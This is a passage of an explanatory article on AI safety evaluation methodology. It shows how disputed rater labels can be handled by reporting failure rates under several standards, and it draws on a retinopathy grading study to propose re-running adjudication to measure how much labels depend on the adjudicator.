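But evaluators can make a yes-or-no decision without a yes-or-no label for every conversation. They can calculate the result under each defensible standard and see whether the decision changes. The invented test set of 100 conversations has ten agreed failures and six disputed replies that never ask about suicide. Suppose five other replies are disputed because they never mention that the user is talking to an AI.

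| What counts as a failure, besides the ten agreed ones | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 10% |
| Not mentioning the AI | 15% |
| Not asking about suicide | 16% |
| Both | 21% |

If the company's limit is 25%, the model passes under every standard and nobody needs to settle either dispute. If the limit is 8%, it fails under every standard. If the limit is 18%, the decision depends on whether both omissions count, and the people responsible for the release know they have to settle that question. With a single adjudicator's labels, they would see only one of the four rates and might not know there was a choice.

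Comparing models can be even easier. The second model in the original example failed ten times whether or not the suicide rule applied. On that dispute, it is at least as safe as the first model under either standard, so a company could prefer it without resolving the dispute.

Counting each disputed reply as half a failure would be simpler but less informative. With only the six suicide replies in dispute, it would give a rate of 13%, which neither standard produces. Half a failure makes sense when raters lack a fact, such as what the woman said earlier, that has an even chance of showing the reply to be unsafe. It makes less sense when raters have all the facts but disagree about the rule.

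This approach has weaknesses too. Every disputed rule doubles the number of possible standards, so ten rules would give 1,024 combinations. Evaluators would have to choose a few coherent ones. Somebody also has to decide which standards are defensible. A company could leave out the one under which its model fails, and a critic could invent one that no model would pass. Publishing the list before the test, with outside input, would make it harder for either to do this.

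### Repeating the adjudication

Evaluators can check how much the labels depend on the people who settled them, whichever method they choose. Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, did this for three methods at a centre that grades eye photographs for clinical trials. They graded photographs of 129 eyes on a 12-step scale. In the first method, two readers graded each eye and a senior reader settled any difference. The second used a majority of three or more readers, and the third used a single reader. The researchers then repeated each method from start to finish, with two new readers and a different senior reader for the first method.

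All three methods gave similar grades the second time, with weighted kappas above 0.8. The majority vote had the highest kappa but left 11% of eyes without a grade, compared with 1.5% for the other two. It may have looked more consistent partly because it dropped the eyes that were hardest to grade. Domalpally and colleagues recommend the senior-reader method because it combines high agreement with few missing grades.

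An AI evaluation can run a smaller version:

1. Draw a random sample of the cases that the first adjudicator or panel settled.
2. Give them to a second adjudicator with the same conversations and the same written policy, but without the first ruling or the original raters' labels. If a panel made the first rulings, use a second panel.
3. Count the rulings that change from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe.
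4. Report the failure rate under each set of rulings, and the difference between them.

Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 conversations. The raters agree on 900 and label 80 of those unsafe. An adjudicator rules 40 of the other 100 unsafe, so the failure rate is 12%. A second adjudicator reviews 50 of the 100 contested cases. She changes 12 rulings from safe to unsafe and two from unsafe to safe, a net increase of ten failures. If she had ruled on all 100, she would probably have found about 20 more failures than the first adjudicator, for a rate of about 14%.

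The two adjudicators' results therefore differ by about two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly one to three. This hardly matters if the limit for release is 20%, but if the limit is 13%, the model passes with the first adjudicator and would probably fail with the second.

Both counts in the third step matter. If 12 rulings had changed in each direction, the failure rate would have stayed the same even though the adjudicators would have disagreed on nearly half the sample. That disagreement matters to anyone who uses the labels to score a judge model.

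Two adjudicators give only a rough idea of how much a wider group's labels would vary, and they may agree because they share a background. The readers in Domalpally and colleagues' study were all certified, had more than ten years of experience and worked at the same centre. A company that takes its second adjudicator from the same team as the first is mostly testing whether its training works. It would learn more from someone who trained elsewhere and has no stake in the result.
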